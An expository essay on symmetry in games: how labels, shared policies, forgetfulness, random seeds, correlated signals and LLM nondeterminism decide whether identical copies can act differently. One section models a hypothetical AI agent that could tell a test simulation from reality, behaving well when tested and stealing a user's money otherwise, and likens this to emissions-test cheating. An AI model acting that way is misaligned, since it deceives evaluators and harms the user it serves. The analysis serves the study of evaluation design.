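M and B look alike, since each pays 10 against one of Player 2's options and nothing against the other. But T pays 6 against L and 7 against R, which distinguishes L from R, and we can then identify M as the row that pays 10 against L. A consultant who missed this and insisted on giving M and B equal probability would find no equilibrium. If Player 1 ever plays T, then Player 2 does best with R, and Player 1 should switch to B. If Player 1 never plays T and mixes M and B evenly, this can be optimal only if Player 2 also mixes evenly, but then T pays 6.5 while M and B each pay 5.

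Labels on different players' options can combine in the same way. Suppose each player in a three-option coordination game has one marked option, and the two marked options don't go together. Player 1 can then identify their own marked option, the option that goes with Player 2's marked one, and the remaining one. Player 2 can do the same, so the two marks remove all the symmetry among the six options.

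Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics prove that adding labels can only enlarge the set of equilibria a consultant may recommend. When no symmetry is left, every Nash equilibrium is admissible, and the consultant needs a further rule, which they call a meta-norm, to choose among them. The rule "choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone" is enough for the odd object on the table, but not for chicken. If one car is red and the other blue, "red swerves" and "blue swerves" are both admissible, but each favours a different driver, so the players still need a convention about colours.

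### The penny games without labels

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, analyse matching and mismatching games in which the players may not use labels. They call a strategy neutral if relabelling the options doesn't change it. With $n$ options, a neutral strategy must give each option probability $1/n$, because if two options had different probabilities, swapping their labels would change the strategy. This is therefore the only neutral strategy in either game, and it is an equilibrium in both. Two players who use it match with probability $1/n$ and differ with probability $(n-1)/n$.

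With two options, both probabilities are 1/2, so the matching and mismatching games are equally hard. With five options, the players win the matching game one time in five and the mismatching game four times in five. Ballestero and colleagues also show that a player who randomises evenly gets these averages whatever the other player does, and that no other strategy can guarantee more. By this classical standard, the mismatching game is more attractive whenever there are more than two options.

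Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input always choose the same option, however many options there are. The program's strategy isn't neutral, since it favours a particular option, but it favours the same one for both copies.

We can combine this with the definition of a symmetry to see which labels matter in the two-option games. Suppose that the players randomise independently, and that their strategies must respect every symmetry that their shared labels leave in place. The highest chance of winning is then:

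| What shared labels distinguish | Matching game | Mismatching game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The options | 1 | 1/2 |
| The players | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The options and the players | 1 | 1 |

If the labels distinguish only the options, exchanging the players is still a symmetry, so both players must choose heads with the same probability. They can both choose heads, which wins the matching game, but they can't plan for one to choose heads and the other tails. If the labels distinguish only the players, swapping heads and tails for both players is still a symmetry, so each player must randomise evenly. To be sure of winning the mismatching game, the players need a plan that uses both kinds of label, such as "Player 1 chooses heads and Player 2 chooses tails".

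Copies that cannot tell which copy they are fall in the second row. They do better in the matching game than in the mismatching game because they share labels for the options but lack the labels for the players that mismatching needs. The consultant gives up on recommending A because another consultant may have used that name for a different option. Two copies with the same input are like two clients whose consultants fill in the same notebook in the same way. Each consultant's choice of A is still arbitrary, but both make the same choice, so the clients will match if they follow it.

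Sharing a name helps only if the name refers to the same thing for both copies, and it did not for the copies with the crossed wires. Seating can also make a shared name refer to different things, without any tampering. Suppose four copies play the game with the four identical objects, sitting one on each side of a square table with the objects arranged in a square between them. If the program contains the rule "take the object at the far left", each copy takes a different object, so they are certain to lose.

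### How hard is it to find the symmetries?

A theory that requires players to respect the symmetries of their game assumes that they can find them, which can be difficult in large games. *Computing Game Symmetries* proves that deciding whether a game has any symmetry besides the trivial one is exactly as hard as deciding whether one can rearrange the points of a network and get the same network back. It also proves that deciding whether some symmetry puts one player in another's place is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. When the paper appeared in 2025, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for either network problem, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Both results hold even for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

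Finding a game's symmetries is hard because many options may have to be renamed at once. An algorithm can find them in polynomial time if the options keep their names and only the players change places, or if there is a fixed limit on the number of options per player. So shared labels for the options, which help copies to match, also make it easier to work out which players are in the same position.

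If the players know some of a game's symmetries, finding an equilibrium that respects them is no harder in the worst case than finding any Nash equilibrium, which is already hard. It becomes easy when so many options are interchangeable that only a few distinct kinds remain. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, since all its options are of one kind and everyone must randomise evenly. The problem is also easy in two-player zero-sum games, where a polynomial-time method finds an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without first working out what the symmetries are.

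Requiring players to use the same strategy can also turn an easy problem into a hard one. Suppose a symmetric two-player game has payoffs between 0 and 1 and equilibria that are hard to find, and both players are given one new option. If exactly one player uses it, both get 2, and if both use it, both get −10. Two players who may act differently have an easy solution, in which one takes the new option and the other takes any old one. Players who must use the same strategy have to mix the new option with the old ones, and the old ones must be in the proportions of a symmetric equilibrium of the original game, so they still have to solve the original hard problem.

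The contrast is sharpest in common-payoff games, where every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. Without a symmetry requirement, anyone can find a best equilibrium by picking the cell with the highest number in the payoff table. If the strategies must respect given symmetries, the players may be unable to reach that cell, as in the mismatching game, and have to search among probabilities instead. *Computing Game Symmetries* proves that finding an equilibrium under this restriction is as hard as the general problem that gradient methods solve by taking small improving steps until no small step helps. Barring a major breakthrough in complexity theory, no method can do fundamentally better. The hardness result already holds for five players in fully interchangeable positions, and work by Ghosh and Hollender lowers that number to two.

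## How well can agents do if they must all follow one policy?

Sharing a policy doesn't lower a team's performance when its members need to agree. When they need to differ, the drop in performance depends on how many members there are, how many options they have, and whether they can randomise independently.

### The chance that everyone differs

Suppose that $N$ agents each choose one of $K$ options and win only if no two choose the same one. They all use the same probabilities but make separate random draws. If every option has the same probability, we can add the agents one at a time. The first has nobody to collide with. The second avoids the first with probability $1 - 1/K$. If it does, two options are occupied, so the third avoids both with probability $1 - 2/K$, and so on. The chance that all $N$ differ is therefore

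$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right).$$

No shared policy does better than choosing every option with equal probability. Suppose two of the options have probabilities $x$ and $y$. A winning combination uses each option at most once, so the chance of winning has the form $A + B(x+y) + Cxy$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend only on the other options' probabilities and are never negative. Moving probability between the two options leaves $x+y$ unchanged, and $xy$ is largest when $x = y$. Evening out two unequal probabilities therefore never lowers the chance of winning, and the team can keep doing it until all the options are equally likely.

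| Agents | Options | Best chance that all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/9 |
| 5 | 5 | about 3.8% |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.04% |
| 23 | 365 | about 49% |

In every row, the best chance that all agree is 1, since the policy can put all its probability on one option. The last row is the birthday problem, in which at least two of 23 people probably share a birthday. Having more options than agents raises the best chance that all differ, but ten agents need about 430 options for a 90% chance, and twenty need about 1,800.

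Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove both bounds for teams of AI agents and point out that they depend only on $N$ and $K$, so a better model or prompt can't beat them if all the agents still sample from one distribution. The losses compound over successive steps. If two agents must divide eight targets in four steps, taking a different target each time, their chance of never colliding is at most $\frac78 \times \frac56 \times \frac34 \times \frac12$, or about 0.27.

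Two agents with somewhat different policies face a weaker limit. The overlap of their policies is the sum, over all options, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show that the agents choose the same option with probability no greater than the overlap, and that they are certain to choose different options only if the overlap is zero. So no fixed pair of policies is ideal for both matching and differing.

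Sometimes agents that share one policy do best by all taking the same action. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that get a reward of 1 if they all choose option a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. The second plan's chance of success is calculated as in the Platonia dilemma. Even if each robot chooses b with the ideal probability of 1/10, the plan works only 39% of the time, so its reward would have to be about 2.58 before it was worth attempting.

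A team can also recover the whole loss without giving every agent its own policy. In another of their examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two neighbouring ones. A group is worth 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can't get drink. If all four butlers share a policy, their best option is to hold drink with probability $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59, which makes each group worth 1.66 on average. If only opposite butlers must share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, making every group worth 2.

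The loss is smaller still when the agents have private information that can differ. Suppose two robots on the same team want an item that only one can use. It is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each robot's need is independently high or low with equal probability, and each robot knows only its own. If one robot is aggressive and the other cautious, the aggressive one gets the item. If both are cautious, a random one gets it, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability $p = 1/6$ when it is high. The team then averages $5 + p/2 - 3p^2/2$, or about 5.04. (Emmons and colleagues report 4.28, which seems to be a slip, since two robots that are always cautious already average 5.) If the robots could follow different policies, with one always cautious and the other aggressive whenever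 its need is high, the team would average 5.25.

### What one agent could gain by departing alone

In common-payoff games, once a team has tuned its shared policy as well as it can, no single agent can improve the team's payoff by departing from it. This holds even though the shared policy can fall well short of what the team could achieve if its members followed different policies.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one that needs to go home and one that needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they both serve the same group, so this is the mismatching game with one point added to every outcome. The best shared policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the two split up half the time wherever the other goes, so neither can do better by changing its policy alone.

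Their theorem generalises this. A shared policy is a local optimum if no small change to it, made by all the agents at once, raises the payoff. In a common-payoff game whose players are in interchangeable positions, every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Local optimality concerns only small changes that everyone makes together, but it guarantees that no agent can raise the payoff by changing its policy alone, however large the change. The theorem also covers games like that of the butlers, where only some players share a strategy.

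To see why, suppose that a shared policy is not an equilibrium, so one agent could switch to option a and raise the payoff by $g$. Now let every agent switch to a with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise act as before. With probability close to $N\epsilon$, exactly one agent switches, and the team gains $g$ on average whichever agent it is, because their positions are interchangeable. Two or more switching could be disastrous, but the probability of that is at most about $N^2\epsilon^2/2$. With two agents and $\epsilon = 1/1000$, a single switch is about 2,000 times as likely as a double one. Making $\epsilon$ smaller raises this ratio without limit, so at some point the gains outweigh the losses. The team could therefore improve its policy by a small shared change, so the policy wasn't a local optimum.

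The mismatching game shows both effects. If both players choose heads with probability 0.4, they win 48% of the time. If one player switched to always choosing heads, this would rise to 60%, but if both did so, they would never win. If both instead raise the probability to 0.41, they win 48.4% of the time.

If copies on a team choose the policy that is best for them all to follow, none of them can do better by deviating alone. Their policy is therefore a symmetric equilibrium, even if one worries that this is the wrong test for copies because it considers one copy deviating while the others don't. This result depends on the copies having a common payoff. In chicken, the best shared policy is for both drivers to swerve, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is for both players to cooperate, but neither policy is an equilibrium, because one player can gain at the other's expense by deviating.

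The converse of the theorem is false. In a third version of the taxi story, each group is large enough to need both taxis, so the taxis are playing a matching game. Tossing a coin is still an equilibrium, since neither taxi can do better by changing its policy alone, but it is the worst policy the taxis could share.

Developers often train a single set of parameters for a whole team of AI agents. The theorem implies that if this training reaches a local optimum, retraining just one agent can't raise the payoff, so anyone who wants a better result must change at least two. Although the local optimum is an equilibrium, other local optima may be better. When Emmons and colleagues ran two search methods on randomly generated games, a single run found the best known shared policy between 24% and 93% of the time, depending on the type and size of the game.

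### Two agents changing together

When two agents change in opposite directions, the picture is quite different. Start from the coin toss in the mismatching game and let Player 1 choose heads with probability $\frac12 + d$ while Player 2 chooses it with probability $\frac12 - d$. They now differ with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12+d\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12-d\right)^2=\tfrac12+2d^2.$$

If both had moved in the same direction, the probability would have been $\frac12 - 2d^2$, and if only one had moved, it would have stayed at $\frac12$. The coin toss is therefore a saddle point. It is the best policy for copies, who must move together, but players who move in opposite directions do better. As soon as one player leans towards heads, the other strictly prefers tails, and the two can reach certain success.

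Emmons and colleagues prove that this is typical. Except in games with certain exact ties, a locally optimal shared policy remains locally optimal when the agents may change their policies separately if and only if it involves no randomising. For the ten robots, the policy "everyone chooses a" remains locally optimal even though a better asymmetric plan exists, because small changes don't lead to that plan.

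They then measured how often the best shared policy is a mixed one. For each combination of two to five players and two to five options, they generated 100 common-payoff games with random payoffs between −100 and 100. They used 20 runs of their search methods on each game and kept the best policy. That policy was mixed in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and options. It was never mixed in a second class of games, designed so that the highest payoffs always go to players who choose the same option.

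We can check the smallest case by hand. A symmetric game with two players and two options has three payoffs: one if both choose the first option, one if both choose the second, and one if they differ. Mixing is best exactly when the payoff for differing is the highest, which happens one time in three if the payoffs are random, compared with the 36 in 100 that Emmons and colleagues found. So players fairly often need to differ, even in games not designed to require it, though real tasks may well look more like the second class.

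They also tested how much damage players can do by changing their policies separately. In the games with mixed optima, they made tiny changes to each player's payoffs, chosen to do the most damage, and let every player switch at once to whatever was then best for it. The original payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game. In the mismatching game, for example, if both players come to prefer heads slightly, each one's best reply to a player who tosses a coin is to choose heads, so they match every time.

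### A driver who forgets

A single agent that forgets can face the same restriction as a team of copies. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver sits in a bar, planning the way home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Missing both means a night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed another.

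The ideal plan is to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, but the driver can't follow different rules at places that seem identical. Always turning off yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. A driver who continues with probability $q$ at each exit expects

$$4q(1-q)+q^2=4q-3q^2,$$

which peaks at 4/3 when $q = 2/3$. The random draws at the two exits must be separate. If the driver tosses one coin in the bar and sticks to the result, the two choices will be the same, and the expected payoff is at most 1. Copies that share their random draws have the same problem.

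Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation, due to John Isbell, in which a forgetful decision-maker is an organisation of agents who have the same interests, act on different occasions and follow the same instructions. We could replace the driver with two such agents, one at each exit, who don't know which exit they are at, without changing any of the numbers. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* adds that the correlation between the driver's two decisions arises just from imperfect memory.

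The link also explains when randomising helps. If an agent uses its policy for only one choice, the expected payoff is linear in each probability, so some definite choice is always at least as good as a random one. If the same policy governs two choices in the same episode, the expected payoff can peak at a probability between 0 and 1, as it does for the driver and in the mismatching game. With three choices, the expected payoff is a cubic. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-exit version of the driver's problem in which the payoff is 0 at the first two exits, 10 at the third and 1 for missing them all. The driver does best by continuing with probability 20/27, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.83, compared with 10 for a driver who can count exits.

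A team whose members follow different policies also resembles a forgetful agent. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this idea to bidding in the card game bridge. We can treat two partners as one player who, on moving to the second seat, forgets the cards seen in the first. This player has a milder problem than the absent-minded driver or a team of copies, because it still knows which position it is in and they do not.

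Piccione and Rubinstein devised the example to raise a puzzle about changing one's mind. Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3. On average the driver reaches the second exit two times for every three times at the first, so on arriving at an exit it seems reasonable to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. If a change of plan would apply only to this exit, turning off yields $\frac25 \times 4 = \frac85$ on average. Continuing yields 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 8/5, so the driver has no reason to change. But if the driver supposes that a change made now will also apply at any later exit, the plan no longer looks best. Under that supposition, the only plan the driver would have no reason to change is to turn off with probability 5/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, when evaluated from the bar.

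In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that only the first test is correct and that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, argue that both ways of reasoning are plausible and that the model doesn't determine which one applies.

The first test is like Nash equilibrium for a team, except that it applies to a forgetful agent. Both consider changing one choice while the others stay fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes the test, which closely parallels the theorem about teams. According to Tewolde and colleagues, a plan passes exactly when no small change in its probabilities has a positive first-order effect on the payoff. Some bad plans therefore pass, such as tossing a coin in the matching game, where small changes have no first-order effect because the payoff is at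 a minimum.

Passing the test may still be the best a large team can do. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every problem. When they tried commercial software that guarantees the best answer, it failed on all but tiny problems.

### An agent that cannot tell a test from the real thing

The AI agent that a user tests in a simulation before letting it handle their money fits the same pattern. If the payoffs are 1 for investing, 3 for stealing and 0 for stealing in the simulation, the best single policy for both the simulation and reality is to steal with probability $p = 1/4$, which gives an expected payoff of 9/8.

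*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* uses this case to argue that there seems to be no sharp line between being absent-minded, being several copies of one agent, and being one of several symmetric players who use the same strategy. A team of two players matches the forgetful agent only if the players don't know their roles and must use the same strategy. If they know their roles, the one in the simulation invests, the other steals, and they get 3. If they don't know their roles but can use different strategies, they can still get 3/2.

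Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the absent-minded driver as two agents who are equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that these agents have an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which is more than the original driver can achieve.

| What the agents can do | Mismatching game | Driver | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
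| Share a policy and all random draws | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share a policy but draw separately | 1/2 | 4/3 | 9/8 |
| Follow different policies without knowing their positions | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Know their positions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In the simulation example, having to use the same policy in both runs hurts the agent and helps protect the user. An agent that knew which run was real would always invest in the simulation and steal in the real run. At its best shared policy, the agent invests in both runs 9/16 of the time, gets caught 1/4 of the time, and robs the user 3/16 of the time. A second simulation would remove the incentive to steal altogether, because the agent's payoff would become $(1-p)^2(1+2p) = 1 - 3p^2 + 2p^3$, which is highest at $p = 0$.

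Tewolde and colleagues compare such tests to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. They add that the agent must also forget whether it has already acted in a simulation. If the agent knows that the user runs exactly one simulation and remembers that simulation, it can infer that the next run is real.

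## What physical differences let copies act differently?

### The same program in the same state

Suppose two copies of a program each choose once and exchange no messages. Suppose also that the program is deterministic, meaning that its current state and input fix its next state. If both copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they will be in the same state after every step, so they will make the same choice.

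A cleverer program doesn't help. Each copy could try to predict the other and do the opposite, but both reason the same way, so if one settles on tails, both do. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it in full, each simulation must contain another simulation, and neither copy finishes. In general, deterministic algorithms can't break symmetry among identical machines, a result that *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) traces to work from 1980.

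Copies can act differently only if their starting states differ, their inputs differ or something in them is not deterministic. The difference must also affect the choice. A robot whose program ignores its thermometer acts the same way in a hot room as in a cold one.

### Random sources

Two copies that randomise independently can win the mismatching game half the time, but most software has no truly random source. It uses a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. In the argument above, the generator counts as part of the program and the seed as part of the state, so two copies with the same seed draw the same numbers.

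Fraigniaud and colleagues model the cases in between, where some machines share a random source and others have their own. For example, suppose three copies each choose heads or tails once, with probability $p$ of heads, and win if exactly one chooses heads. With three separate sources, they win with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, which is at most 4/9. If two copies share a source, those two always agree, so the copies win only when the pair chooses tails and the third chooses heads. This has probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. If all three share a source, they always agree and never win.

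Machines sometimes share randomness by accident. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random SSH keys, which computers use to identify themselves when they connect. In another study, about one in 172 RSA security certificates collected online had a key that shared a factor with someone else's, which is enough to break both.

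Cloud companies also create near-perfect duplicates on purpose. Amazon's Lambda service runs customers' code on small virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real hardware. Preparing a new one can take up to a minute, while restoring one from a saved image of its memory can take as little as 4 milliseconds, so starting many clones from one image saves time. But Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021) warn in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* that the image includes the state of any random-number generator, so the clones share it. Supplying the operating system with fresh randomness doesn't fully solve the problem, because many programs have their own generators, which they seeded before the image was saved.

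The clones could then produce identical encryption keys. They could also fail at a task much like a mismatching game. When a server is overloaded, well-designed programs wait a random time before retrying, so they don't all retry at once. Clones whose random number generators are in the same state would pick the same delay.

One remedy Brooker and colleagues describe is to erase the generator's state when the machine is suspended, so that each clone finds zeros there and fetches a new seed. Another is to give every restored machine a new "generation ID". Microsoft's version is a random 128-bit number, which can itself serve as a seed. Brooker and colleagues' version for Linux is an increasing counter. Two clones of the same image could see the same new count, so the counter signals that each clone needs a new seed but doesn't supply one.

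### Player numbers

Microsoft's IDs almost certainly differ between clones, but in the mismatching game they work no better than flipping a coin. Suppose the program plays heads if its ID is even and tails if it is odd. Each clone sees only its own ID, and two random numbers are both even or both odd half the time. No other deterministic rule does better, because each one sorts the possible IDs into a heads group and a tails group, and two independent draws land in different groups at most half the time.

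The numbers 1 and 2 work much better, because a copy that sees 1 knows that the other sees 2. There are also intermediate cases. Suppose somebody deals the copies two different numbers from a pool of $n$, where $n$ is even. The best rule assigns half the pool to heads and half to tails. Whichever number the first copy gets, $n/2$ of the remaining $n-1$ numbers are in the other half, so the copies differ with probability

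$$\frac{n}{2(n-1)}.$$

The chance of success is 1 for a pool of two, 2/3 for a pool of four and 5/9 for a pool of ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the pool grows. Success is therefore certain only if the copies' numbers differ and each number carries information about the other.

The copies must also apply the same rule. With the numbers 1 and 2, they can win by following either "1 takes heads and 2 takes tails" or the reverse. If Copy 1 follows the first rule and Copy 2 follows the second, both choose heads and lose. Numbering the copies replaces the problem of choosing different options with the problem of choosing the same rule, which is a matching game. Copies are good at matching games, whereas two strangers who each pick one of the winning rules by tossing a coin win only half the time.

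Even copies can get this wrong if they look at their numbers too early. Suppose the program first reads its number and then looks for a winning rule that gives heads to that number. Copy 1 settles on "1 takes heads and 2 takes tails", Copy 2 settles on the reverse, and they both choose heads. Running the same program guarantees a common rule only if the number plays no part in selecting the rule. (A problem about numbered copies by Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, turns on a similar difficulty.)

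### What each copy can observe

Differences in surroundings can often replace player numbers. If two cars meet head-on on a north–south road, each can use a compass to tell whether it is heading north or south. The rule "go if you are heading north, otherwise swerve" then works every time. In 1973, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term "uncorrelated asymmetry" for a feature like this, which distinguishes the players without affecting their payoffs.

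A thermometer is less useful than a compass. Two delivery robots in different rooms will probably get slightly different readings, but the rule "go if it is above 20 degrees" fails if both rooms are at 22. The rule "go if your room is the warmer one" would nearly always work, but a robot with only its own thermometer can't apply it, because it can't infer the other room's temperature the way each driver can infer the other's compass reading.

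The robots could still use the last decimal place of the reading. If electrical noise determines that digit separately in each room, the rule "go if it is even" works like a private coin toss. So there is no sharp line between a sensor and a random source. When two copies each choose once, how often they can act differently depends on how their readings are related. Identical readings never make them act differently, independent readings do so at most half the time, and readings that are always opposite do so every time.

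### A traffic light

Somebody can also build a device that gives the copies opposite readings. Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, a set of lecture notes, uses a version of chicken with a very bad crash:

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

In the symmetric equilibrium each driver stops with probability 100/101. Stopping always yields 0, and the drivers must be indifferent between stopping and going, so each expects 0. Copies that share a policy and draw independently can do very slightly better. If each goes with probability $q$, each expects

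$$q(1-q)-100q^2=q-101q^2,$$

which peaks at 1/404, or about 0.0025, when $q=1/202$.

Now suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green, and both drivers go on green and stop on red. A driver who sees green knows that the other is stopping, so going yields 1 and stopping yields 0. A driver who sees red knows that the other is going, so stopping yields 0 and going yields −100. Neither gains by disobeying the light, and each averages 1/2, about 200 times what copies can get without it.

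This is another correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, states the condition as an inequality. Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that chance recommends option $j$ to Player 1 and option $k$ to Player 2, and let $u_1$ be Player 1's payoff. Player 1 has no reason to disobey if, for every recommendation $j$ and every alternative $q$,

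$$\sum_k p_{jk}\,\bigl[u_1(j,k)-u_1(q,k)\bigr]\ge 0.$$

The same must hold for Player 2. At the traffic light, the sum is $\frac12(1-0)=\frac12$ for a driver who sees green and $\frac12(0+100)=50$ for one who sees red. A mixed Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two recommendations are independent.

A light that makes drivers take turns doesn't help in every version of chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, taking turns gives each driver an average of 4.5, which is less than the 6 they get if both always swerve.

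### Why a public signal is not enough

An ordinary traffic light can let exact copies on different roads act differently, because it shows each road a different colour. A lamp that looks the same to both copies gives them the same input, so they respond to it in the same way.

In classical game theory, a public signal can do more than this. Aumann gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The players watch a single coin toss. On heads, Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 defects, and on tails they do the reverse. Each then averages 3, which is better than always cooperating. (The plan is not an equilibrium, since whoever is supposed to cooperate would gain by defecting.)

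In Aumann's plan, both players see the same coin but respond to it differently, so each must already know which player it is. Exact duplicates who watched the coin would both cooperate or both defect. If they had player numbers, they could follow the plan, but the numbers alone would let one cooperate and the other defect, so the coin would only make the arrangement fair.

### Does correlated equilibrium suit real players better?

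In the discussion of the two penny games, Abram Demski argued that correlated equilibrium is usually a better abstraction than Nash equilibrium, because real players have an environment full of things that could serve as signals. Demski suggested that if nobody had invented traffic lights, drivers would probably correlate on something else, especially if they were very intelligent, and that this might even explain why people used to consult animal entrails. Nash equilibrium fits better when players have no environment beyond what the model explicitly includes.

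A theorem of Aumann's supports this preference on other grounds. Suppose the players start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world, including what each of them will do, and then receive different information. If it is common knowledge that they all maximise their expected payoffs given what they know, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Nobody has to randomise, because the probabilities can describe what one player doesn't know about another's choice. A Nash equilibrium requires a further assumption, such as that the players know each other's strategies, which Aumann calls "rather restrictive".

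Bunthut, who had posed the puzzle about the penny games, was suspicious of correlated equilibrium because its signals are "already semantic". In the definition, chance recommends an option, such as "go", whereas a physical lamp only turns green. A theorist who labels the signal "go" has assumed that the players agree that green means go. Bunthut also recalled a result that correlated equilibria are easier to learn, which seemed odd if the concept just adds something to the game. Demski replied that in such results the players' own past moves serve as the signal.

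The objection about meaning seems right for strangers, who need a convention about colours before a traffic light can help them. It has much less force for copies, because their program can interpret the colours either way. "Stop on green, go on red" works equally well if both copies follow it, and they will. But copies can't make the light show them different colours. Whoever installs it has to wire its two sides differently, so the asymmetry between the drivers comes from the wiring.

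### Can two agents be physically identical?

There is one strict physical limit on copying. The no-cloning theorem states that no procedure can take a system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives a short proof for a qubit, the simplest quantum system. Its state is $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$, where the squared sizes of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities of getting 0 and 1 on measurement. Two copies of it would be in the state

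$$\alpha^2|00\rangle+\alpha\beta|01\rangle+\alpha\beta|10\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle.$$

The coefficients contain squares and products of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but quantum systems evolve linearly. A machine that correctly copied $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ would therefore turn the original qubit into $\alpha|00\rangle+\beta|11\rangle$, which is a different state unless $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. The two qubits in this state always give the same result when measured, like two players who act on the same coin flip, whereas two true copies would give independent results.

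If two agents each carried a qubit in the same state, with $|\alpha|^2=|\beta|^2=\frac12$, and chose by measuring it, they would choose differently half the time. The determinism argument wouldn't apply to them, even though they were physically identical. The no-cloning theorem doesn't rule out such a pair because, as Aaronson notes, someone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to a distant place, but it destroys the original, so it never produces a duplicate.

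Whether any of this matters for people is an open question. Microscopic fluctuations can affect whether a neuron fires, for instance by opening and closing its sodium-ion channels. Aaronson reports that neuroscientists don't know how much of this apparent randomness comes from quantum effects. He thinks quantum mechanics alone doesn't determine whether a brain can be copied well enough to predict its decisions.

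The theorem doesn't apply to classical information, which includes the memory of an ordinary computer. Two clones of a virtual machine can start with exactly the same bits, but they usually diverge soon afterwards, when they read a clock or receive different requests. Even with the same memory and the same inputs, two copies of a large language model often give different answers.

### Language models that give different answers

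A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible token. Operators can make it choose at random, favouring high scores, or set its "temperature" to zero so that it always takes the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero, identical requests should therefore get identical answers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, though all 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 responses went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

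The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A model's token scores depend on a huge number of sums. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then computed from different text.

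Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to how a graphics chip schedules the many calculations it runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time. The lab attributes the variation mainly to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software chooses the order of addition partly based on how many requests are in the batch.

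Later measurements support the batching account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch. The two runs alone always matched token for token. They also had a small model answer 256 maths questions alone and in a batch of 32, and 53.8% of the batched answers differed somewhere from the ones it gave alone.

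The number of other people using the server can affect a model's choice, even though the model can't observe that number and no rule in its program refers to it. Two copies could therefore be in the same situation as far as either can tell and still choose differently. Exact duplicates are guaranteed to make the same choice only if the definition of an exact duplicate includes the arithmetic that the hardware actually performs.

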